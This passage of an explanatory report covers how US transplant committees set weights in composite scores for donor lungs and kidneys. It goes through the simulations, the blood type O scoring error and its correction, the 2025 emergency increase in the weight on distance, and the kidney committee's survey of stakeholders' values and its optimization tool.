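The committee treated these weights as a starting point. In November 2020 it chose four alternatives for simulation, some deliberately extreme. The table lists these alternatives, taken from the OPTN (2020) minutes for 19 November, beside the weights the OPTN finally adopted. "Biology" covers blood type, height and antibodies, each of which can make a donor hard to find.

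| Attribute | Committee's AHP | Urgency 2:1 | Urgency 1:1 | High distance | High biology | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 29% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 13% | 14% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| Biology | 17% | 17% | 17% | 11% | 40% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
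| Placement efficiency | 6% | 6% | 6% | 40% | 11% | 10% |

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a government contractor, ran the simulations. Its program replays the donors and candidates of 2018 and 2019, ranks the candidates under the rules being tested, and uses hospitals' past behaviour to predict which offers they would accept. In February 2021 the registry reported that the 2:1 and 1:1 options each cut waiting-list deaths by about half. The high-distance and high-biology options also had fewer deaths than the old rules. When someone asked how well such forecasts match reality, registry staff said a check on an earlier policy change had found that the forecasts got the direction of change right, though their numbers were imperfect, according to the OPTN (2021) minutes for 18 February.

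Four simulations leave most possible weights untested. In *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS describes how it helped the committee explore the rest by combining simulation with regression and optimization. Each simulation shows what one set of weights would do. A regression fitted to many simulated policies can then estimate the results of weights that nobody has simulated. Optimization searches those estimates for the weights that do best on one goal, such as preventing deaths, while holding another, such as travel distance, at a chosen level. Repeating the search at different levels traces the efficient frontier.

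*Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and Cohen, 2022) presents this approach as a way to combine data with ethical theory and stakeholders' views. The committee still had to choose a point on the frontier.

Its members looked for the point on each curve where further changes in a weight brought little benefit. According to the OPTN (2021) minutes for 31 March, that point was about 10 per cent for proximity and 15 per cent for under-18s. The MIT curve for biology showed differences between blood types growing as the weight rose, so members were wary of setting it too high. They settled on 15 per cent, split equally among blood type, height and antibodies.

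The committee set the weight for children above 15 per cent because hospitals might turn down more offers than the simulations assumed. Re-ranked match runs showed that at 20 per cent most children were still at the top, though some very sick or hard-to-match adults overtook the least sick children. The members accepted this. One pointed out that too much weight on children could disadvantage short women. The weights recorded at that meeting added up to 105 per cent, so the committee's leaders had to correct them afterwards.

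Two choices remained: whether urgency should count twice as much as survival or the same, and how much weight distance should get. The registry simulated six combinations over two years of patients. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, give the results:

| Urgency to survival | Weight on placement efficiency | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (miles) | Lungs likely to fly | Recipients who died within two years |
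|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | | 435 | 195 | 81.3% | 23.4% |
| 1:1 | 10% | 260 | 353 | 79.0% | 23.4% |
| 1:1 | 15% | 269 | 283 | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| 1:1 | 20% | 280 | 236 | 69.4% | 24.1% |
| 2:1 | 10% | 231 | 345 | 78.2% | 23.7% |
| 2:1 | 15% | 236 | 288 | 73.5% | 24.1% |
| 2:1 | 20% | 247 | 245 | 70.6% | 23.9% |

With a 1:1 ratio, lowering the weight on distance from 20 to 10 per cent prevented 20 deaths in two years and lengthened the median journey by 117 miles. Moving from 2:1 to 1:1 at the 10 per cent level added 29 deaths on the waiting list, but more lungs went to people who, by the registry's estimates, were expected to live longest after a transplant. The simulation could follow recipients for only two years, and the difference in deaths over that time was too small to distinguish from chance. The committee was therefore accepting more deaths on the waiting list in exchange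 for a benefit that would mostly come after the two years simulated.

Members argued over this in June 2021. Supporters of 2:1 said that nobody could accurately predict survival after a transplant, partly because the OPTN did not collect data on conditions such as coronary disease. Supporters of 1:1 wanted recipients to get as much life as possible from each lung. The chair, Erika Lease, also invoked fair innings, since equal weights favour younger adults. The committee chose 1:1 and asked the public to comment on that choice. It gave distance a weight of 10 per cent, which led to fewer deaths and smaller differences between regions. On 17 June it voted 13 to 0 to send the proposal out for comment (OPTN 2021, minutes).

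The OPTN's board approved the policy in December 2021, and *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (OPTN, 2022) sets out the weights: 25 per cent for urgency, 25 for survival, 15 for biology, 25 for patient access (20 for under-18s and 5 for prior living donors) and 10 for placement efficiency. A candidate under 18 therefore gets twice the maximum points for being near the donor, and would outrank an otherwise identical adult at any distance.

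The new rules took effect on 9 March 2023. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by the MIT team, projected that they would reduce waiting-list mortality by about 20 per cent, whereas the registry's simulation of the same weights had shown 40 per cent fewer deaths. Both forecasts favoured the new policy, but the gap between them is a reason not to read much into differences of 20 or 30 deaths between versions.

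### The missing blood type check

Patients with type O blood make up about half of the lung waiting list. They can receive only type O lungs, which patients of every other blood type can also receive. The old preference for identical blood types had kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score replaced that preference with points for patients who are hard to match.

Blood type had a weight of 5 per cent, but no patient could earn anything close to 5 points for it. The committee had put blood type, height and antibodies on one steep curve, which reserved high ratings for patients who could accept almost no donors. If p is the share of donors that a patient cannot accept, the rating was

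(100^p − 1) / 99

A patient whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor gets a rating close to 1. Blood type O rules out half of donors, which gives a rating of 0.091, worth only 0.455 points. In November 2020, a committee member had warned that such a curve might eliminate the priority for blood type. UNOS staff replied that all three traits measured access to donors, and that the committee could add weight later if the simulations showed a need.

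In the simulations, however, the transplant rate for type O patients appeared to rise under the new rules, from 1.54 per patient-year to at least 1.84. The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but now feared this would be unfair to everyone else. MIT's Sloan business school quoted Nikos Trichakis of the MIT team as saying that the new system was projected to be more equitable across blood groups.

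The first monitoring report arrived in July 2023. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) compares the three months before and after the change. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, and the share of type O lungs that went to them fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent. Type O patients also waited longer and were sicker than others when they received a transplant.

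Registry staff investigated and found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra type O transplants it predicted were therefore impossible. The mistake affected only the forecasts. The real matching system screened out incompatible donors correctly, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the US agency that oversees the OPTN.

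Counting donors by blood type might have exposed the problem in 2021. Type O donors made up 50 per cent of lung donors in 2019, so type O patients could receive at most about half of all transplants, but the simulations gave them just over 51 per cent.

To correct the score, the committee's leaders compared 11 rating scales. The analysis also tried weights of up to 20 per cent on blood type, but changing the scale generally helped type O patients more without raising deaths overall. The committee chose a shallower curve and stretched it so that type O would receive the full 5 points:

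| Blood type | Donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Type O's lead over type A grew from 0.4 points to 4.7, although the weight on blood type stayed at 5 per cent. Being type O now earned half as many points as the whole distance scale could give. The median travel distance was expected to rise from 359 to 409 miles. After a two-week public comment period, the board approved the change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later.

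### Results since the correction

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared adult candidates in the six and a half months before the correction with those in the six and a half months after. They adjusted for differences in patients' urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47). This took it from 40 to 52 per cent of the rate for type A patients before the correction. The estimated share of type O patients who died or became too sick for a transplant while waiting fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent.

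Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from March 2023, with the same total number of transplants:

| Blood type | Transplants, original points | Transplants, corrected points | Deaths, original points | Deaths, corrected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 696 | 754 | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| A | 728 | 679 | 30.8 | 34.9 |
| B | 228 | 218 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
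| AB | 73 | 73 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 1,725 | 1,725 | 104.5 | 104.6 |

Deaths here include patients whom hospitals removed from the list because their condition had worsened. Over six and a half months, the original points moved about 58 transplants away from type O patients, which increased their risk by the equivalent of four to five deaths but barely changed total deaths. A committee that tracked only total deaths, the dominant figure in the simulations, would have missed the harm to type O patients. The estimate assumes that the change in points, not a change in the mix of donors, caused the shift in transplant rates. Lyden and colleagues found much the same shift using only the first four months of each period, which makes that assumption more plausible.

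The correction also narrowed the gap between taller candidates, who get transplants faster, and shorter ones, though nobody had set out to change it. Before September 2023, a candidate 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a candidate 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42. Adding points for one trait in a weighted sum makes all the others count for relatively less, and the result can be hard to predict.

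Comparisons with the rules before March 2023 are rougher, because they don't adjust for changes in patients or donors. Lyden and colleagues cite OPTN monitoring in which the transplant rate for type O patients fell by about 15 per cent when the composite score began, then rose by about 20 per cent after the correction, roughly restoring the old rate. The death rate among type O patients on the waiting list fell by about 32 per cent when the score began, even though they were getting fewer transplants, and stayed the same after the correction. The initial fall was probably because the new score was better at getting lungs to the sickest patients in time.

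*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, finds that under the composite score, transplant rates have risen, waiting-list mortality has fallen, and short-term survival after transplant has not declined. Access seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some patients with antibodies that rule out many donors. Type O patients, those with the most restrictive antibodies, and patients at hospitals that are cautious about accepting organs are still at a disadvantage.

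The simulation forecast travel much better. It predicted that the median distance would rise from 195 miles to 353 under the adopted weights. HRSA reports that the actual median was 193 miles before the change, 379 in the summer of 2023, and 417 in the three months after the blood type correction. The 2026 review also reports a rise in *allocation out of sequence*, in which organs go to patients out of ranked order.

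## US donor lungs and livers: the fight over the weight on distance

The lung committee took about three years to settle on a 10 per cent weight for distance. In November 2025 the OPTN's board raised it to 15 per cent, five weeks after telling the committee to look for changes. HRSA had pressed for action because organs were increasingly going to patients out of ranked order. The committee doubted that distance was the main cause of this, and patients' groups feared that more people would die waiting. Patients and hospitals had already fought over distance in court, when the rules still relied on map boundaries.

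### Lawsuits over local areas

Until late 2017, donor lungs went first to patients in the donor's donation service area. Each area is served by one *organ procurement organization*, which recovers organs and offers them to transplant hospitals. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old patient in New York, sued the federal health department. She objected that lungs could go to a healthier patient inside the donor's area while a sicker one waited just across the boundary.

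The OPTN changed the rule within days, before any trial. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) explains that an emergency action on 24 November replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital and left the wider zones unchanged. The 2023 score later abolished this circle.

Liver patients in New York, California and Massachusetts brought a similar case in 2018, and the OPTN agreed to replace local areas and regions with circles for livers too. Hospitals and patients, mostly from the South and Midwest, then sued in Atlanta in 2019 to keep more livers near home. A judge suspended the new rules within days of their start in May 2019 but let them resume the following January. They took effect again on 4 February 2020, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*.

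### What regions gain and lose by sharing

Regions that recover many organs relative to the size of their waiting lists fear that wider sharing will send those organs to more crowded areas. Patients in the crowded areas want the same chance of a transplant as equally ill patients elsewhere. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) uses a mathematical model of waiting lists to work out when both sides can gain.

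In the model, merging lists saves organs that would otherwise go to waste because nobody compatible is waiting nearby, and every region can share in that gain. It also moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with many patients, which helps the second group at the expense of the first.

In one example, Region 1 recovers five times as many organs as Region 2 but has only a third as many new patients. A transplant gives some patients 2 units of benefit and others 1. Half of Region 1's patients are in the high-benefit group, compared with five out of six in Region 2. Okada's formulas give these average benefits per patient, counting anyone who never gets a transplant as 0:

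| Rule | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| One list, high-benefit patients first | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| One list, no region worse off than alone | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The second, utilitarian rule maximizes total benefit regardless of where patients live. Region 1 loses under this rule even if its patients win every tie, because Region 2's many high-benefit patients rank ahead of Region 1's low-benefit ones.

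The third rule adds a minimum requirement for each region. It can run as a single ranked list with a lottery when patients register, which places 46 per cent of Region 1's low-benefit patients above Region 2's high-benefit patients. The requirement reduces the total benefit by about 6 per cent, and it applies only to a region's average. Region 1's low-benefit patients still get 0.17 on average, down from 0.26 with separate lists, while its high-benefit patients do better than before.

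Okada also fitted the model roughly to 2023 data on kidneys in 11 US regions. A single list that gave every patient the same chance produced 2.58 per cent more transplants than separate lists but left four regions worse off. In the worst-hit region, a patient's chance of a transplant fell by 34 percentage points. Another policy produced the same number of transplants and left no region worse off. Protecting regions does not reduce the number of transplants in this version because every patient gains equally from a transplant. The figures are only illustrative, since the model has one type of kidney and Okada assumed rather than estimated that any given patient has a 20 per cent chance of being compatible.

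A rule that no region may lose implies that residents are entitled to the organs their region keeps today, which Holman disputed. The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds, because regions that lose can go to court, as the liver hospitals did.

### Lungs offered out of order

Allocation out of sequence rose after the new lung score began in March 2023, and about 15 per cent of lungs were allocated that way in 2024. In September 2025 Raymond Lynch, the head of HRSA's organ transplant branch, asked the OPTN for a plan to fix this if it wanted to resume work on similar scores for other organs. The memo, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025), also lists unsettled questions about how to measure the problem. For instance, the OPTN had no administrative definition of a primary offer and had not decided which ranking to count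 when staff used several for the same organ.

HRSA suspected that the new score had made lungs harder to place. According to the OPTN minutes for 30 October 2025, the median number of transplant hospitals among the first 25 candidates had risen from about 8 to 15. A hospital has an hour to respond to the first offer and half an hour to respond to each later one, so reaching the 20th candidate can take around 11 hours. Staff who are short of time may go straight to a hospital that is likely to accept.

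Some of the evidence fits this account. Allocation out of sequence was more common when more hospitals appeared near the top of the ranking. HRSA officials said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation more than in the West.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Most out-of-sequence lung allocations happened early in the ranking, before staff had to contact many hospitals. The median time between the first and last electronic notifications had also fallen since the new score began. Members said that a small number of procurement organizations accounted for most out-of-sequence cases, and an HRSA representative suggested that skipping candidates had become a learned behaviour.

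At the committee's meeting on 14 October, HRSA's representative cited research in which lungs allocated out of sequence had travelled farther than others. That would be unexpected if staff were skipping candidates to avoid long journeys. A member from one procurement organization said it had placed five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the donor's family or hospital had limited the time available and one because of a late refusal. The member asked for national figures on why lungs were allocated out of sequence, but HRSA's representative said the available information was of low quality, according to the OPTN minutes.

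HRSA's better argument, which did not depend on the cause, was that if staff can ignore the ranking, the weights a committee has negotiated no longer decide who gets the lungs. The departures also affected some groups more than others. Type O patients, whom the 2023 correction was meant to help, received 87 per cent of type O donors' lungs when staff followed the ranking and 78 per cent when they did not. Across all organs, HRSA estimated that allocation out of sequence had affected one organ in five during the previous year and about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. Officials added that it exposed the OPTN to legal liability and diverted money from patients to lawyers.

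These are good reasons to make people follow the ranking. They are weaker reasons to change it, and several committee members preferred enforcement.

### Two votes on 17 November

In mid-October the committee had been working on the weight for blood type. Its simulations suggested that increasing this weight would narrow the gap between type O patients and others without raising total deaths or travel. But on 16 October the board asked it to consider changing the points for distance. Preliminary simulations showed that more weight on distance would widen the gap.

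On 30 October the committee opposed any change it expected to increase deaths on the waiting list. It wanted to monitor more closely the procurement organizations that often departed from the ranking, and to introduce faster the measures the board had already approved, such as better filters to spare hospitals offers they would refuse. Some of these measures were waiting for approval from the federal budget office. HRSA's representative said the agency would not tell the committee which policy to make, but that the problem needed attention soon.

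On 7 November the committee's chair, Matthew Hartwig, warned the board that more weight on distance risked more deaths (OPTN (2025) minutes). The board asked for a proposal by 20 November.

Researchers had less than two weeks to simulate alternatives. The existing rating scale gave a patient 1,000 miles from the donor about 70 per cent of the distance points, and the three new scales gave far-off patients less. The committee compared them at the following weights, against a median of 16 hospitals in the first 25 places under the existing rules:

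| Option | Share of distance points left at 1,000 miles | Hospitals in first 25 places | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1, weight 18% | 50% | 14 | Stable |
| Scale 2, weight 15% | 25% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3, weight 10% | 25% | 15 | More noticeable rise |

Scale 3 also gave full points to everyone within 100 miles. Each option cut the median journey, recently about 500 miles, by roughly 100 miles. Removing one or two hospitals from the top of the list is a modest gain, because the new score had added about seven.

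Nobody simulated whether more lungs would go to patients in the right order. According to the OPTN minutes for 13 November, a member asked whether this could be simulated and was told that human behaviour was too unpredictable to model. The committee had forecasts of the likely drawbacks but not of the main benefit. A representative of the transplant registry warned that allocation out of sequence might instead increase, because hospitals would try to make up for the access their short and type O patients had lost.

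Members also worried about particular hospitals and patients. Marie Budev, the committee's previous chair, said her large, central hospital already had to fly for nearly all its lungs, and that remote hospitals could suffer. The vice chair, Dennis Lyu, feared that a steeper distance scale would move the system back towards the old circles. The simulations suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and for the shortest candidates, most of whom are women.

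By mid-November, allocation out of sequence was already falling, and several members wanted three to six more months of data. The OPTN minutes for 17 November record 12 votes for no change during a monitoring period and none for any of the new scales. Lyu then asked which scale members would choose if the board insisted on one. Nine chose scale 2 with a weight of 15 per cent, which had the smallest effect on children, and three abstained.

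Three days later Hartwig told the board that, in HRSA's own data, allocation out of sequence had fallen significantly, especially for lungs, to near its level before the 2023 score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once scrutiny eased, and what the decision would mean for the paused scores for other organs. They then voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase to 15 per cent, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes for 20 November. The resolution required public comment within six months of the start date, and the change would expire after 12 months unless the board acted again.

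### How 25 per cent became 23.6

The board took the five extra points for distance from every other attribute in proportion. Those attributes had shared 90 per cent and now share 85, so each old weight is multiplied by 85/90, or 0.944. Medical urgency, for example, goes from 25 to 25 × 85/90 = 23.61. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the full set:

| Attribute | Old weight | New weight | Change |
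|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25% | 23.61% | −1.39 |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.61% | −1.39 |
| Biology | 15% | 14.17% | −0.83 |
| Under 18 | 20% | 18.89% | −1.11 |
| Prior living donor | 5% | 4.72% | −0.28 |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% | +5.00 |

A proportional cut leaves the exchange rates among the first five attributes unchanged. Urgency loses only 1.39 points, but the value of the full distance scale relative to the full urgency scale rises by more than half, from 40 per cent (10/25) to 64 per cent (15/23.61).

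The rating scale makes a bigger difference still. Suppose one patient is beside the donor hospital and an otherwise identical patient is 1,000 miles away. Under the old rules, the first had about 10 distance points and the second about 7. With scale 2 and the new weight, the first has 15 and the second 3.75:

| Rules | Nearer patient's lead | Lead as a share of the urgency scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old scale, weight 10% | 3 points | 12% |
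| Old scale, weight 15% | 4.5 points | 19% |
| Scale 2, weight 15% | 11.25 points | 48% |

The distant patient now needs about four times as large an advantage in urgency as before to rank above the nearer one. Most of that increase comes from the new scale, although the board's resolution specified only the weight and referred to "the approved rating scale". HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* announces the changes to both the weight and the scale, which are meant to shorten journeys, simplify placement and improve compliance.

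The emergency change took more than five months to reach patients. It was still pending in February 2026, and the OPTN executive committee's minutes described it as a response to an HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026). It took effect on 7 May.

### Patients and doctors object

On 24 February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' charity, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN with the support of 17 other groups. It asked when the public could comment, when the new weights would start, and why the board had acted when the problem had "largely resolved itself". It also objected that the board had overridden "unanimous opposition from the Lung Committee".

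That phrase describes the first vote on 17 November but omits the second, in which nine members named 15 per cent as their fallback and nobody voted against it. The board's minutes present that fallback as the committee's recommendation. They mention the committee's unanimous "discomfort" with a change, but not the 12 votes for leaving the score alone.

Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* also gives an incomplete account of where the points came from. It says that the board took them from categories such as height, antibodies and blood type, but those three together lost 0.83 of the five points, while urgency and survival lost 2.78. Patients with few compatible donors may still be hurt most, because they are more likely to need lungs from far away.

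The OPTN accepted public comments until 3 July. The foundation provided a template letter, which nearly 350 people had used by the time it announced a joint campaign with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation. Many of the published comments therefore repeat the same four objections, and their number is better evidence of strong feeling than of a wide range of arguments. Some people added their own circumstances. Karen Kinsey, who has a rare lung disease and antibodies against most donors, wrote that she feared how long she would have to wait under the new score.

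Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital in Florida, wrote about older patients with scarred lungs, who can deteriorate quickly but earn fewer points for expected survival, and so may depend on offers from a wide area. The two doctors pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. Filtering would save those hospitals trouble, but the procurement organization still has to work through every hospital that has not set a filter.

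Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, thought the delay of several months showed there had been no emergency. Sinha wanted the board to restore the old weights or, failing that, to take all five points from the priority for children, cutting it from 20 to 15. The second option would leave the weights on urgency and biology unchanged, and only under-18s would lose points. A proportional cut is one of many ways to distribute the loss, though it can look like a neutral default.

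Sinha also defended one effect of the old local areas. A hospital that could draw on only a small pool of donors had reason to hesitate before listing an extremely ill patient who would probably die before an organ arrived. Sinha argued that wider sharing weakened this restraint and encouraged doctors to refer patients later, when they were sicker. Sinha offered no data for this and conceded that the effect on patients' total lifespan is difficult to prove.

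According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the heart and lung society objected that the OPTN had shown neither that the problem existed nor that the remedy would work. There is little evidence for the first objection, since HRSA's preliminary analyses had documented a rise after the new score began, but the second is harder to answer.

### The candidates who moved down

Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, including the registry's Maryam Valapour, used records of 3,917 adult candidates at 61 hospitals to estimate how the new rules would reorder patients. In their study, published in the journal *CHEST*, 23.9 per cent of candidates who had ranked in the top 10 for a donor fell out of the top 10 under the amended score, according to the trade magazine RT. Hard-to-match patients, such as those with type O blood, lost the most priority.

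A patient who falls out of the top 10 may still get a transplant. In about a quarter of cases, nobody in the first 25 places accepts the lungs, and a patient who moves down the list for a distant donor may move up for a nearby one. The top 10 are not always the sickest patients, because the score also counts survival, age and biology. The result is good evidence that the change affects who gets early offers, but it does not show how many more people will die.

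The study also compared regions by the number of compatible donors available to a patient, counting distant donors for less. Even under the old weights, this figure was about 30 per cent lower in the West than in the Midwest. The new weights reduced it in every region and widened the gaps. Patients' chances of a transplant cannot all fall too, because the number of donor lungs has not changed. The widening gaps are more worrying, and they bring back the conflict in Okada's model, with patients near many donors gaining priority over those far from them.

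### After the comments closed

HRSA's representative told the committee that it would take about two months to see whether a new policy improved compliance, partly because procurement organizations have 30 days to close their records. The committee could then withdraw or adjust the policy if it harmed a particular group. A registry representative replied that deaths on the lung waiting list are too rare for a small increase to show up so quickly. Patients might also survive the longer wait but reach surgery in much worse condition, which a count of deaths would not show.

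On 5 June, a month after the new weights took effect, a board member asked for a public display of out-of-sequence allocation by organ, to help judge the lung decision. HRSA was still building one, according to the OPTN (2026) minutes. Out-of-sequence allocation had fallen close to its earlier level before the weights changed, so a low rate in 2026 would not show that the extra five points had caused it.

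The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the opponents' campaign page, says the comment window has closed but mentions no later board decision. Under the November resolution, the emergency weights expire in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them.

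## US donor kidneys: from a survey of values to 50,000 simulated policies

The OPTN's kidney committee began work on a composite score much as the lung committee had, by choosing attributes, drafting rating scales and running an AHP exercise. It then relied far more heavily on computer simulation than the lung committee had. HRSA halted the project before the score was used to rank any patients.

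The score would have replaced rules that sort patients into classes and rank those classes according to the quality of the kidney. The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) measures quality as a percentile, and a low number means the kidney is likely to last. For the best fifth of kidneys, patients whose antibodies rule out practically every donor come first. They are followed, in order, by nearby patients who once donated an organ, nearby children, and nearby patients who have lost, or are about to lose, every way of having dialysis. The committee's chair has described the system as based on kidney quality and waiting time.

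### Who answered the survey

Between January and March 2022, 431 people compared eight types of patient, two at a time. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports two results, one counting every participant equally and the other counting six groups equally. The last column below shows how the second method weights individual participants.

| Group | Share of participants | Influence of one person if groups count equally (hospital professional = 1) |
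|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 1 |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 6 |
| Patients | 10% | 6.5 |
| Organ procurement staff | 8% | 8 |
| Tissue-typing laboratory staff | 6% | 11 |
| General public and others | 1% | 65 |

Larkin gives both versions because the raw result leans towards the views of hospital staff. Counting groups equally reduces this bias, but professionals make up four of the six groups, so their combined share falls only from 90 per cent to two thirds. Laboratory staff then count for as much as patients, and a sixth of the result comes from about four members of the public. Neither version gives much influence to people waiting for a kidney, because most of the "patients" had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Everyone else in that group made up less than 5 per cent of all participants.

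Medical urgency ranked first on average across the groups, and placement efficiency (nearness to the donor) ranked last. The answers to the 28 pairs also fit a single order: urgency, patients who are biologically hard to match, children and past living donors (opinion was split between these two), expected survival, waiting time, kidney failure after a liver transplant, and placement efficiency. The existing rules, by contrast, put urgent patients behind three other groups for the best kidneys and rely heavily on waiting time, which came sixth of eight in the survey.

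### What the pairs left out

Most people whose kidneys fail can stay alive on dialysis, so the OPTN counts a kidney patient as medically urgent only when dialysis is no longer possible or soon won't be. One participant called putting such a patient first "a no brainer" and added that the situation was rare. Because so few patients qualify, even a high weight on urgency affects where only a few kidneys go. The same percentage would have a much larger effect in the lung score, where every patient is rated for urgency.

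Several participants said that their answer about distance depended on the kidney. One wrote that lower-quality kidneys "should be used locally to minimize ischemic time", the time an organ spends without a blood supply. But the question described only the two patients, so someone who would fly a good kidney across the country and keep a poor one nearby had to give one answer for both. The committee's design later addressed this with "donor modifiers", which change how much an attribute counts according to the donor. Children, for example, would get their points only for certain kidneys.

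Another participant objected to comparing a child with an adult chosen for long expected survival, because children usually live longer anyway, so a vote for the child may be a vote for survival. One person opposed priority for urgency because it was "very prone to gaming", which is a prediction about doctors that AHP records as a low opinion of urgency.

Four days after the exercise opened, staff changed the description of the "very nearby" candidate to explain that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Anyone who had already answered had compared the two patients without that explanation.

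### Working back from results to weights

The committee's first simulations tested deliberately extreme sets of weights. Larkin and White (2023), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, describe what the committee learned from them:

| Change tested | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| More weight on nearness | Shorter journeys, but fewer transplants for patients with antibodies against most donors |
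| Less weight on waiting time | Lower transplant rates for Black patients and for people with more than five years on dialysis |
| Less weight on antibodies | Lower transplant rates for patients who can't accept 80 to 98 per cent of donors |
| Matching kidneys to patients by expected lifespan across the whole range | Fewer failed transplants among recipients under 50, but fewer transplants at ages 35 to 50 and more failures among older recipients |

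A survey participant who put waiting time low on the list had no way of knowing that this could cost Black patients transplants.

From November 2022, the MIT team that had worked on lungs gave the committee an interactive tool that started from the results members wanted and searched for weights that would produce them. The team also rebuilt the simulator, keeping the same underlying model. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time to simulate one year of allocation fell from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Running 50,000 one-year simulations would take a single computer 34 years at six hours each, but less than nine days at 15 seconds each.

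To use the tool, the committee had to say what each attribute was for. These are some of the objectives it agreed on in early 2023:

| Attribute | Objective |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | High priority, similar to the current rules |
| Children and past living donors | Continued high priority, similar to each other |
| Antibodies | Equal access, with as much as possible for patients who can accept almost no donors |
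| Waiting time | The longest possible median wait among people who receive a kidney |
| Nearness | The shortest possible journeys, especially for lower-quality kidneys |

The waiting-time objective is a way of sending kidneys to the people who have already waited longest. The committee also set constraints requiring differences between races, sexes and regions to be no worse than under the existing rules.

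With this approach, the committee found a faulty rating scale early. In the simulations, patients with blood type B lost access unless blood type had a very high weight. Instead of raising the weight, the committee based the scale on how many patients compete for each compatible kidney. The lung committee found its own blood type problem only after its score had been in use for months.

The tool was less help when members didn't know what they wanted. They looked at five ways of matching long-lasting kidneys to patients with long expected lives, consulted the OPTN's ethics committee, and concluded there was no clear consensus on what to aim for outside the top fifth of patients. The project was designed to remove sharp boundaries, but the members kept one of the sharpest, the existing rule that gives the 20 per cent of patients with the longest expected survival priority for the best 20 per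 cent of kidneys.

Pivo and colleagues highlight four policies that balance the objectives differently. The committee had also worked with policies labelled A to D in January 2023 and a revised set that October, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes for 16 June. Choosing among such policies still involves the conflicts found in the first simulations. A policy that keeps more kidneys near the donor leaves fewer for patients who need a nationwide search to find a match, and one that gives less priority to waiting time leaves fewer for people who have spent years on dialysis.

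Larkin and White note that the simulations hold hospitals' behaviour fixed, so Roth's worry about incentives applies to all these forecasts. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) raises the same objection to optimized policies in general. A faster simulator can compare more policies, but every comparison still assumes that hospitals' behaviour stays the same.

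### Whether the people surveyed gained or lost

Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, looks at the proposals for lungs, kidneys, pancreases and livers and concludes that weights went from being mainly statements of value to being design features in an optimization exercise, which searched for the best predicted combinations of efficiency and equity.

This arguably served the participants better than using their weights would have. A participant can have a clear view about an outcome, such as that patients with blood type B should have the same chance as everyone else. Whether that requires a weight of 5 or 30 per cent depends on the rating scale, the mix of donors and every other weight in the formula, and nobody can work that out while filling in a questionnaire. Using a computer to find the weight that delivers equal access follows the participant's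 view more faithfully than using an AHP percentage.

But this works only if the objectives come from the people whose values are supposed to count, and here they only partly matched the survey. One objective treats children and past living donors alike, which reflects the survey's split between them. The survey's clearest result was that participants put urgent patients ahead of every other group, but the committee chose to keep these patients' priority similar to the current rules, which put them fourth for the best kidneys. Participants also ranked waiting time near the bottom, but the committee set out to maximize it.

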